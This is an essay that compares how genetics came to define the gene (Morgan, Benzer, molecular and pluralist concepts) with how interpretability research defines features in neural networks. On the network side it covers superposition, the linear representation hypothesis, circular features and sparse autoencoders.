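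According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word "gene" in 1909 and deliberately left open what genes were. Thomas Hunt Morgan began to give them a location a year or two later. Two genes that assort independently stay together half the time when a parent passes them on. In fruit flies, Morgan found pairs that stayed together more than half the time but not always, which is called linkage. He concluded that these genes lay on the same chromosome, and that paired chromosomes sometimes exchange segments, or recombine. The further apart two genes are, the more often an exchange separates them. If exchanges separate A from B in 5 per cent of cases, B from C in 3 per cent and A from C in about 8 per cent, B must lie between A and C. Morgan's group used this reasoning to map the fly's genes into four linear groups, one for each pair of chromosomes.

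*Historical Development of the Concept of the Gene* (Portin, 2002) describes the gene of this period as an indivisible unit of transmission, recombination, mutation and function. In this view, exchanges took place between genes, never inside them, a mutation changed a whole gene from one version to another, and each gene did one job. No experiment had shown that these four units were the same size. Exchanges between points very close together are so rare that fly breeders could hardly ever have seen one.

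### Benzer's virus

Seymour Benzer found a way to detect them in the 1950s, using a virus called T4 that infects bacteria. Standard T4 multiplies in two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, B and K. Mutants damaged in a small part of the virus's genetic map, the rII region, multiply in B but not in K. Spreading mutants on K therefore reveals even one standard virus in a hundred million, because only that one multiplies.

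Benzer compared two mutants by infecting strain B with both and putting their offspring on K. An exchange between the mutants could produce an undamaged virus if their damage was in different places, but not if it overlapped. The test could in principle distinguish damage to neighbouring nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA.

Benzer (1959), in *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure*, used this test to find out whether the inside of a gene is also a line. He screened about 2,000 mutants and kept 145 that never reverted to the standard form, since these were the most likely to have lost whole stretches. Each cross gave only a yes or no, but the pattern of answers limits the possible shapes. For example, four segments of a line can't overlap in a ring, each overlapping its two neighbours but not the one opposite. Benzer crossed 19 of the mutants in every possible pair and found an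 order in which all the results fitted a line. Random answers would fit a line less than about once in 10¹⁷ tries. The results for all 145 fitted a line too, although he did not cross every pair.

Benzer used a second test, for complementation, to find out whether two mutants had lost the same function. He infected strain K with both at once. Neither could multiply there alone, but if each made the product that the other lacked, they could multiply together without exchanging any DNA. As a control, he put both mutations in one virus and paired it with a standard one, and this pair always multiplied. The mutants fell into two groups, A and B. Any two mutants from different groups could multiply together, but two from the same group could not. All the A mutations lay on one side of a single point on the map and all the B mutations on the other, apart from a few large ones that crossed the point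 and damaged both functions.

The two tests could give opposite results for the same pair of mutants. r164 and r638 have damage so close together that they rarely recombine, yet they complement each other well. r164 and r168 recombine easily but do not complement each other. So the unit of function is larger than the unit of recombination, and "gene" could no longer mean both.

Benzer had already proposed three words to replace "gene". A cistron is a unit of function, defined by the complementation test. A recon is the smallest piece that recombination can exchange, and a muton is the smallest piece whose alteration produces a mutant. He eventually mapped more than 2,400 mutants to about 300 sites within the two cistrons. His sequel, *On the Topography of the Genetic Fine Structure* (1961), showed that the sites were far from equally likely to mutate, with one site accounting for more than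 500 of the mutations. The recon and the muton both turned out to be a single pair of nucleotides, so biologists had little use for the extra words. Only "cistron" caught on, and a cistron is typically hundreds or thousands of nucleotides long.

### What molecular biology added

For a while the cistron looked like a satisfactory successor to the gene. By the late 1960s, biologists knew that a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and then reads the RNA three letters at a time to build a protein. A gene could then be defined as a continuous stretch of DNA that codes for one protein.

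In 1977 biologists discovered that the stretch of DNA that codes for a protein is often not continuous. In most human genes, the coding parts, called exons, alternate with introns, which the cell cuts out of the RNA before making the protein. The cell can also join the exons in different combinations. For the fruit fly gene *Dscam*, the cell picks one exon from each of four sets, which contain 12, 48, 33 and 2 exons, allowing 38,016 different proteins. In some organisms, cells join RNA copied from different chromosomes.

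Functional units can also overlap, unlike Benzer's two, which lay side by side. The human gene *CDKN2A* codes for two proteins that both restrain cell division. They use some of the same DNA, but the cell groups its letters into threes from a different starting point for each, so the proteins have no sequence in common. A mutation in the shared stretch can damage either protein or both.

The DNA that controls a gene can also be a long way from it. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after they are weaned. Many people of European descent keep making it because of one altered DNA letter, and this trait is dominant. The altered letter is nearly 14,000 letters from the start of the lactase gene, in an intron of a neighbouring gene whose protein helps to copy DNA.

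The ENCODE project, begun in 2003 to catalogue every functional element in human DNA, found such complications almost everywhere. In 2007 Mark Gerstein and colleagues associated with the project proposed defining a gene as the combined stretches of DNA that encode "a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". To apply this definition, we trace the finished proteins or RNAs back to the DNA that encodes them. Products that share DNA belong to one gene, so *CDKN2A* is a single gene with two proteins. Regulatory sequences do not count, so the altered letter that keeps adults making lactase belongs to neither the lactase gene nor its neighbour, although a classical geneticist, who knew only the pattern of inheritance, would have called that letter a gene.

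### Counting human genes

Biologists still don't agree on how many genes humans have, which suggests that a gene is not a sharply bounded thing. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, merged the three main lists of human genes that code for proteins. Each list has about 20,000 entries, and together they contain 21,871. Of these, 19,268 are on all three lists, and the other 2,603, almost one in eight, are missing from at least one.

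Some of the disagreement is about what to count. In 669 cases, a cell copying one gene into RNA runs on into the next, and the lists differ on whether the combined stretch is a gene of its own. Another 429 cases involve pieces of antibody and similar genes, which immune cells cut and join to make complete genes. One of the lists, RefSeq, puts these pieces in a separate category and counts seven larger regions instead. So about 42 per cent of the disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on what each stretch of DNA does.

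Most of the other disputes are about evidence. A stretch may appear as a gene in one list and in another as a pseudogene (484 cases), which is a disabled copy of a gene, or as a stretch whose RNA never produces a protein. Showing that a stretch codes for a protein is much easier than showing that it never does. Maquedano and colleagues therefore looked for signs of natural selection. Selection tends to remove mutations that alter a useful protein, so these should make up a smaller share of common variants than of rare ones. If the ratio of protein-altering variants to variants that leave the protein unchanged is the same in both groups, the supposed protein probably has no function. They estimate that as many as 3,000 of the listed genes may not belong there.

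The curators are slowly settling these disputes by working together. Excluding the run-on copies and the antibody pieces, the number of disagreements has fallen by about a third since 2018. The agreed core is also stable despite new discoveries. *Ensembl 2026* reports about 121,000 newly catalogued protein-coding RNAs, a 2.4-fold increase, but the number of protein-coding genes is still about 20,000. The total for genes of every kind is much less settled. According to *Opportunities for RNA sequencing in physiology*, the September 2025 release of the GENCODE catalogue contained 78,691. *Open questions*, a 2018 article on the gene count, counts as a gene any stretch of DNA that produces a functional RNA or protein, but concedes that this raises the question of what "functional" means.

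### Does classical genetics reduce?

Kenneth Schaffner applied his model of reduction to genetics in the late 1960s. He identified genes with sequences of DNA and expected molecular biology to explain a corrected version of the classical theory. Morgan's maps fit this model well. The order of the genes survived, but the distances needed correcting, because recombination is more frequent in some stretches of DNA than in others. It is also more frequent in women than in men, so a map based on recombination is about 1.6 times as long for women, even though men and women have the same genes in the same places, apart from those on the sex chromosomes.

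David Hull objected in the 1970s that classical and molecular terms do not match one to one. A classical term such as "dominant" covers many molecular mechanisms, and one molecular mechanism can fall under several classical terms. In Mendel's wrinkled peas, about 800 extra DNA letters disable the gene for an enzyme that helps build starch. One working copy makes enough enzyme, so the disabled version is recessive. In humans, losing one of the two working copies of a collagen gene causes a mild form of brittle bone disease, so the disabled version is dominant. Other mutations in the same gene are dominant for a different reason. They produce faulty chains, and each collagen molecule includes two chains from this gene, so if half the chains are faulty, only a quarter of the molecules are sound.

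Hull was right that no bridge law equates dominance with a particular kind of molecule. But biologists can explain each of these cases, and the first two both depend on how much the trait changes when the dose of a protein is halved. Dominance might then have a functional reduction, as temperature does, although the faulty collagen chains show that dose does not fully explain dominance.

Kitcher (1984) went further in *1953 and All That*, arguing that classical genetics has no laws of the kind Nagel's model requires, and that molecular biology has no term that picks out exactly the classical genes. Even if it had such a term, he thought, molecular detail would not improve the best explanation of Mendel's ratios. Genes on different chromosomes assort independently because chromosomes line up in pairs and then separate during meiosis, the process that makes eggs and sperm. The chemistry of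 the fibres that pull them apart makes no difference to the ratios. Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, sets out the reasoning behind this: the molecular processes may vary from one case of meiosis to the next, so the explanation of segregation is what all the cases share.

Kitcher concluded that the division between the two sciences reflects levels of organisation in nature. *Reduction and instrumentalism in genetics* (1992) describes Alexander Rosenberg's reply that Kitcher had shown only the limits of human intellect. Kitcher's position is stronger, because someone who could follow every molecule in every cell would still find that Rr plants pass on R half the time, and that the same account of chromosome pairing and separation covers peas, flies and people. But molecular biology explains why chromosomes pair and separate, so having a good higher-level explanation doesn't show that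 reduction has failed.

Kenneth Waters answered the antireductionists in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won’t Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics* (1990). He pointed out that classical geneticists claimed that a difference in a gene causes a difference in eye colour, other things being equal, and never that one gene by itself makes an eye red. Molecular biology explains the same differences by tracing them to differences in DNA and the resulting differences in the cell's products.

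In 1994 Waters added a definition meant to handle introns and splicing. In his view, a gene is always a gene for a particular sequence in a product, at a particular stage of its production. Suppose a stretch of DNA has an exon of 100 letters, an intron of 500 and another exon of 200. The gene for the first RNA copy is then 800 letters long, and the gene for the trimmed RNA is 300. There is no further question about which is the real gene. If cells sometimes leave out the second exon, we also have to say which cell we mean.

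Waters's definition makes the molecular gene precise, but it doesn't recover the classical one. The altered DNA letter that keeps adults making lactase isn't part of the lactase gene on this definition, since it corresponds to nothing in the enzyme. Waters could correctly reply that molecular biology still explains why the letter makes a difference. His case is therefore strong as a claim about explanation, but weaker if reduction has to identify each classical gene with a molecular one.

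### Two concepts, or none

Lenny Moss suggested in 2003 that "gene" stands for two things. A gene-P is any difference in DNA that predicts a trait. A gene-D is a resource for development, a specific sequence from which the cell makes products that may have many uses in different tissues. The altered lactase letter is a gene-P, while the sequence that codes for lactase is a gene-D. Each concept is sound, but combining them leads people to think that a gene "for" blue eyes contains instructions for making them, when it may be only one of many DNA differences that can prevent eyes from being brown.

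Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz distinguish three concepts of the gene. Their instrumental gene is much like Moss's gene-P, their nominal gene is the standard coding sequence listed in databases, and their "postgenomic" gene is meant for research on complicated cases. *The emergence of the postgenomic gene* quotes their description of postgenomic genes as "images of the target molecule", which a cell can produce only with the help of its wider surroundings. A survey by Stotz and colleagues found that biologists in different fields prefer different concepts.

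Pluralism of this kind fits the facts about lactase and *CDKN2A* better than any single definition, but the concepts are still connected, and researchers often use one to find another. For example, developmental biologists working on fruit flies located a difference by crossing mutants, then isolated the DNA and discovered what its product does. Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, similarly argued that the reference of "gene" could change while later theories refined earlier ones.

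By 1992 Kitcher was willing to say that a gene is "anything a competent biologist chooses to call a gene". If that is all the word means, perhaps biologists should drop it. Evelyn Fox Keller and David Harel report a growing view that the concept has begun to outlive its usefulness, and they propose a new vocabulary in *Beyond the Gene* (2007). They mention a definition that took 25 specialists two days to agree on. It includes regulatory regions that Gerstein's definition leaves out.

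However, difficulty in defining a word is a weak reason to abandon it. Unlike phlogiston, the classical gene meets Robertson and Wilson's condition for keeping part of an older theory, because segregation explains a 3:1 ratio better than a list of DNA sequences does. Biologists have dropped particular claims about genes, such as one gene for each protein, and kept the word.

### How the classical gene fares on the four tests

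The classical gene passes the determinacy test only if we look beyond a single organism. Rosenberg argued that there can be no difference between classical genes without a molecular difference. But a cross can reveal a gene only where its versions differ. If everyone had the altered lactase letter, we couldn't use patterns of inheritance to distinguish it from the letters around it. The set of classical genes therefore depends on the variation in a population, and sometimes on the environment in which the variants produce different traits.

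The gene does well on closure when the predictions are about inheritance. Given the parents' genes and a linkage map, a breeder can calculate the proportions of genotypes in the next generation without knowing any chemistry. There are rare exceptions, such as a variant of one mouse chromosome that males can pass on to more than 90 per cent of their offspring. Predicting the traits themselves is harder, because genes affect one another and the same genes can produce different results in different environments.

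The classical gene fails the uniqueness test. Procedures based on function, recombination and mutation should all have identified the same unit, but the unit of function was a cistron of many nucleotides, while the unit of both recombination and mutation was a single nucleotide pair. The molecular gene does better. Three groups of curators agree on more than 19,000 human genes, although their agreement is not fully independent because they have worked together to reach it.

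The gene's unity depends on which generalisation is being considered. The 800 extra letters in a wrinkled pea and the single altered letter near the lactase gene segregate in the same way, and Mendel's reasoning covers them equally well. But in the cell, the first disables an enzyme while the second keeps one in production, and knowing how the first works would not help anyone predict the second.

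## Features as directions in a network's activations

Unlike geneticists, researchers studying neural networks began with a part they could already see, the artificial neuron, and tried to work out what it represented. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks it then replaces any negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is the neuron's activation.

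Some neurons in image classifiers have an obvious meaning. Google's InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and similar neurons appear in other vision networks. Other neurons respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes one that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neuroscientists find similar cells in brains and call the property mixed selectivity. The problem is worse in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large ones.

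A neuron that responds to both animal faces and cars has the same fault that Kim found in jade. It passes the determinacy test because its activation is definite, but it fails the unity test because learning how the network uses it for cats gives us no reason to expect the same for cars.

A better candidate came partly from work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that if you take the list for "king", subtract the list for "man" and add the list for "woman", you get something close to the list for "queen". A direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change across many numbers, represents gender here, so no single number has to. To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, we take their dot product, which means multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up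 the results. A neuron in the next layer does the same with its weights. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that involves only one number.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues studied how a layer could represent more features than it has neurons, and they call this superposition. The features' directions can't then all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other.

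Three features in a plane are enough to show how this works. Give each a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three read-outs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negatives with zero gives the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at 1, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the read-outs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Replacing the negative with zero leaves the right two features at half their true values. If all three are active at 1, the activations add up to zero, the same as when no feature is active.

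How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 57 per cent. Superposition is therefore worthwhile for sparse features, meaning those that are rarely active.

The example also shows that features in superposition pass the determinacy test only if their possible values are restricted. Adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activations unchanged, so the activations alone don't determine the values. They do if we know that at least one feature is absent and none is negative. We can then subtract the lowest read-out from each of the three and divide the results by 1.5, which turns 0.5, 0.5 and −1 into the correct 1, 1 and 0. But a single neuron with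 a ReLU can't do this calculation, so the information may be present in the activations without being easy for the next layer to use.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so they interfere positively, and setting negative numbers to zero no longer removes all the interference.

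Large networks have much more room for features. The activations passed between layers in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, have 4,096 dimensions. In a space of that size, two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of only about 0.016. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. They also say it is very unclear how far their results carry over from toy models to real networks.

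Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, since some neurons must respond to several features if there are more features than neurons. But *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. If two features lie along the diagonals of the plane formed by two neurons' activations, they don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network uses superposition.

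### What counts as a feature

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend two terms from the philosophy of mind to keep the two senses of "feature" apart. The content of a representation is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Its vehicle is whatever does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for contents, such as the colour red, but also apply it to curve detectors, which are vehicles.

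Whether an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content, and whether it does so with single neurons or with directions is a question about vehicles. The two questions need different evidence. A direction can be a vehicle even if researchers have mislabeled it.

Elhage and colleagues consider the first three definitions in the table below and work with the third, though they are not committed to it. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* uses the fourth. People in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal parts, tend to give the fifth when asked for a definition.

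| A feature is ... | Sense | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | content | includes arbitrary mixtures, such as "cat plus car" |
| a property of the input that people can understand | content | leaves out useful properties that nobody understands yet |
| a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron | content | slightly circular, and hard to check without the larger network |
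| a number calculated from a layer's activations that has some qualitative meaning | vehicle | someone has to judge what counts as a meaning |
| a basic variable in the algorithm that the network carries out | vehicle | there may be no single such algorithm |

These definitions can identify different features in the same network. Suppose a network recognises red, blue and green circles, triangles and squares, and represents colour and shape separately. By the fifth definition, it has six features, three for colour and three for shape. By the second, each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle", is also a feature. A list of nine directions, one per combination, describes every activation just as accurately as the list of six and needs only one active direction at a time instead of two. We could even give each training example its own direction, which would describe the activations perfectly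 without explaining them.

Elhage and colleagues do not count every function as a feature, because they think that genuine features form reliably across models and that "cat" and "car" are identifiable in a way that "cat plus car" is not. Experiments are needed to determine whether features pass this uniqueness test.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. In its weak form, some features are directions, while in its strong form all of them are, and together they account for everything the network computes. The strong feature hypothesis adds that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand.

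There is plenty of evidence for the weak form. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) cites work that found directions for the positions of pieces in the board game Othello, the truth of statements, and the latitude and longitude of places. There are also good reasons to expect the weak form to hold. Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, and Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction. The network would need several layers to extract a feature with a more complicated form.

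None of this establishes the strong form. Researchers have mostly looked for directions, so it isn't surprising that they have mostly found them. The strong form matters because some people hope to check whether an AI system is safe by listing all of its features and looking for dangerous ones, which would work only if anything dangerous were on the list.

Critics of the strong form, borrowing a point from Dennett, argue that a system can know something without representing it anywhere in particular. A chess program probably represents the board, but it need not also represent the rule for how knights move. If it had to look up every rule it followed, it would need further rules for using those rules, and so on without end, so it must follow some rules without looking them up. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through many continuations, may prefer one move because of the combined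 results of its search. We could find a number that records the preference, but there may be no part of the program that represents the reasons for it.

Another objection concerns the requirement that each direction have an understandable meaning. Computer programs often use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, it could be a single direction with a clear job, but we would never discover that job by checking which texts activate it. Even when a direction has an obvious label, the label may not fully explain what the direction responds to. A direction for Arabic text could respond just to the alphabet or also to the grammar, and we have to look at how the network computes it to find out which.

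These arguments show only that the strong form could be false, not that it is false of any actual language model. Nobody has found a tree search like AlphaZero's inside a language model, and the critics would be fairly surprised if someone did. But there is more direct evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction.

### Circles and curves

Engels and colleagues allow a feature to have several dimensions, and define when it can be broken down into simpler features. They call a feature reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it either splits into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be for place names, or is a mixture of parts that are never active together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

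A circle is a simple example of an irreducible feature. Each point on it has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. Once we know the first, at most two values of the second are possible, so the coordinates aren't independent. Rotating the circle doesn't make them independent, because rotation leaves the circle unchanged.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features in real models using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months.

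They then tested whether models use the circles. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" In the activation for the word "Monday", they moved the point on the circle to a different day and set everything else to its average value. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Having the circles does not guarantee that a model can calculate with them. GPT-2 has them too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, compared with 31 for Mistral.

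*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. To correctly continue a text with a fixed maximum line width, the model has to determine whether the next word will fit. Its input is a series of numbers standing for words and parts of words, which doesn't include the length of each line, so the model has to keep count of the characters.

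Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95 per cent of the variation took six dimensions, even though a straight-line formula predicts the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). When they substituted the average for a different count, it changed whether the model started a new line. Removing all six dimensions damaged predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions.

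Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension isn't enough to represent the character count. First, to keep 150 equally spaced counts far enough apart to distinguish along a single direction, the activation for the last would have to be 150 times as large as for the first. On a curve, all the activations can be about the same size. Second, the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. If each were a single number, their dot product would just be one multiplied by the other. A count of 40 and a width of 50 would give 2,000, while 90 and 100 would give 9,000, although both lines have 10 characters left. On a circle, the dot product depends only on the angle between two points, so it can be largest whenever a certain number of characters remain. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but parts of the network rotate it to line up with the curve for width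 in much the same way.

A smooth curve can also be drawn through a set of activations when the points between them don't represent intermediate values. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to the time of day, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far.

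They also moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day and asked the model to predict the hour when a train would leave. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size almost at right angles to the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's later activations changed in seven steps. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. The points in between are well defined but not useful, like the odd-or-even property of a gas.

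This weakens the claim that the circle is one irreducible feature, although the seven days still share a plane and so aren't represented by a single direction. A line through two corners of a heptagon would account for two sevenths of the inputs, whereas a line could account for only a tiny part of a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues noted that points between the days would strengthen their case. The result may also be specific to weekdays, since there are exactly seven of them, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

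### Represented in one form, computed in another

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Small networks trained only to do modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, often calculate with circles, but Llama does not get the answer by moving halfway round its circle of months.

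They showed this by taking the part of the activations that carries the answer in one problem and copying it into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and it never gave a month. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of their layer, do the addition for ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

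Knowing about the circle of months would therefore not be enough to predict what the model does. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. The circle gives no reason to expect this question to be harder than "eight months after October", because moving 20 places on a circle of twelve is the same as moving 8. In 63 per cent of the tests on such mistakes, the model had computed the right sum, 30 in this case, and then failed to convert it to a month. The circle describes how the model represents a month, but it fails the closure test as an account of how the model gets from one month to another.

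This is compatible with the experiment of Engels and colleagues. The circle at the word "August" encodes which month the question mentions, so changing it changes the answer, even if the model does the addition in another form. But it counts against their conclusion that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model than the ones they tested. It doesn't support the strong form of the linear hypothesis either, because the model represents the sum using several other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4 and 14 are at the same point.

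### Can the hypothesis absorb these cases?

Defenders can answer that circles and curves are still linear in an important sense. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are, because each lies in a small flat part of the activation space. They propose a revised hypothesis in which activations are sums of many sparse features, each with a few dimensions and nearly at right angles to the others. This is the kind of correction Schaffner described. The new version keeps superposition and the addition of features but drops the requirement that each feature be a single direction. It also explains why that requirement seemed to work, since a one-dimensional feature is a special case.

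Another reply, from Gurnee and colleagues, is that the same structure can have two correct descriptions. They found ten one-dimensional features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Two or three are active at a time, and combining them reconstructs the curve for all 150 counts quite closely. So the count is both a position on a curve and a pattern of activity in ten directions. An unsupervised method found the ten directions before anyone knew about the curve, and finding the curve by hand took researchers a lot of time.

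The most general reply is that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as its features. Elhage and colleagues point this out, and add that even their examples of non-linear representations could be seen as linear ones with more exotic features. This is true, but it makes the hypothesis too easy to defend, because with enough directions we can describe any activations as a sum of a few of them, as in the list that gives each training example its own direction.

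Robertson and Wilson's condition for keeping an old theory is useful here too. A description in terms of single directions should explain something better than the alternatives do. For the character count, such a description is good for showing which parts of the network to look at. The curve better explains how the network compares the count with the width, because one rotation replaces many interactions between separate features. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of using the separate features a "complexity tax".

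### When does a unit have one meaning?

Researchers moved from neurons to directions because they wanted units that were monosemantic, meaning that each has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this goal is underspecified, because researchers use five different criteria for it:

1. The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
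2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
4. It plays a single causal role in the network's computation.
5. Nobody can split it into smaller components.

A unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A direction that is active only on pictures of dogs but never on greyhounds meets the first criterion and fails the second. A counter like the one described earlier would have a single causal role, but the inputs that activate it might have nothing obvious in common. A direction for dogs in general could meet the first four criteria and fail the fifth if it splits into directions for separate breeds.

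The usual automatic method for scoring units is closest to the third criterion. A language model describes the inputs that activate a unit, and the score depends on how well the description predicts when the unit is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that if descriptions can be any length, a unit for five unrelated concepts can score as well as a unit for one, because the description can list all five. The animal-and-car neuron could pass such a test. Kim objected to this kind of long list joined by "or", and a high score for one is not evidence that the unit represents a single concept.

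*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* sorts the criteria for monosemanticity into three groups. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that causally affects the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

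This is a clear improvement, because a good label no longer counts as proof of a good unit. But someone still has to choose the level of detail, so a unit can have a single meaning for one purpose and several for another. Williams and colleagues would welcome this, since they argue that there is no more reason to expect one true way to divide up a network than one correct level for studying an animal, and that we should judge each division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. That seems right as long as the choice of level is the only choice left open. Their argument doesn't make every division at a given level equally good, just as Robertson's defence of coarse-graining doesn't make every choice of cells a good one.

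The right level for describing the character count depends on the question. We can treat the count as one variable to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku started a new line before "aluminum", and splitting it into ten features adds nothing to that explanation. But to explain how the model builds up the count, we have to break the curve into parts, because many separate components in the first two layers each contribute a piece of it.

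## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

The method that found the circle of months was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the most widely used tool for finding directions in a network's activations without deciding beforehand what they should represent. SAEs are easy to put to the uniqueness test, because anyone can train a second one on the same network, with a different size, training data or random start, and check whether it finds the same directions.

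### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in the activations at one place in a network and is trained to reproduce them by combining a few directions from a fixed dictionary. In the small version of GPT-2, each activation passed between layers is a list of 768 numbers. An SAE for this model might have a dictionary of 16,384 directions, each also a list of 768 numbers. Researchers call each entry a latent, which leaves open whether it corresponds to a feature that the network uses.

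The encoder, the first half of the SAE, calculates a value for every latent from the activation x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

Here W_enc and b_enc are numbers learned in training, and σ replaces negative values with zero. In a well-trained SAE, only a few dozen of the 16,384 values are above zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

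The directions are the columns of W_dec, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over activations from a large collection of text:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f.

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total value of the latents, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly from meaningless directions.

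The penalty applies to the latents' total value, although penalising the number of active latents would be more natural. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a small change in a latent's value usually leaves that number the same, so training would get no signal about which way to adjust the value. Halving every value and doubling the length of every direction would halve the total-value penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. The penalty also makes values too small. If a single latent is active and its correct value is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2.

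A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each activation, with k often between 32 and 150.

Neither version rewards directions for being meaningful. Researchers hope that if activations are sums of a few feature directions, the most compact way to describe them will use those features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and if its units are atomic, meaning they can't be broken down further. They tested SAEs for completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

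### Larger and smaller dictionaries

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that latents often split as the dictionary grows, which they called feature splitting. One SAE had a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, for digits and for encoded text. If larger SAEs only drew finer distinctions, dictionaries of different sizes could all be correct, like maps at different scales.

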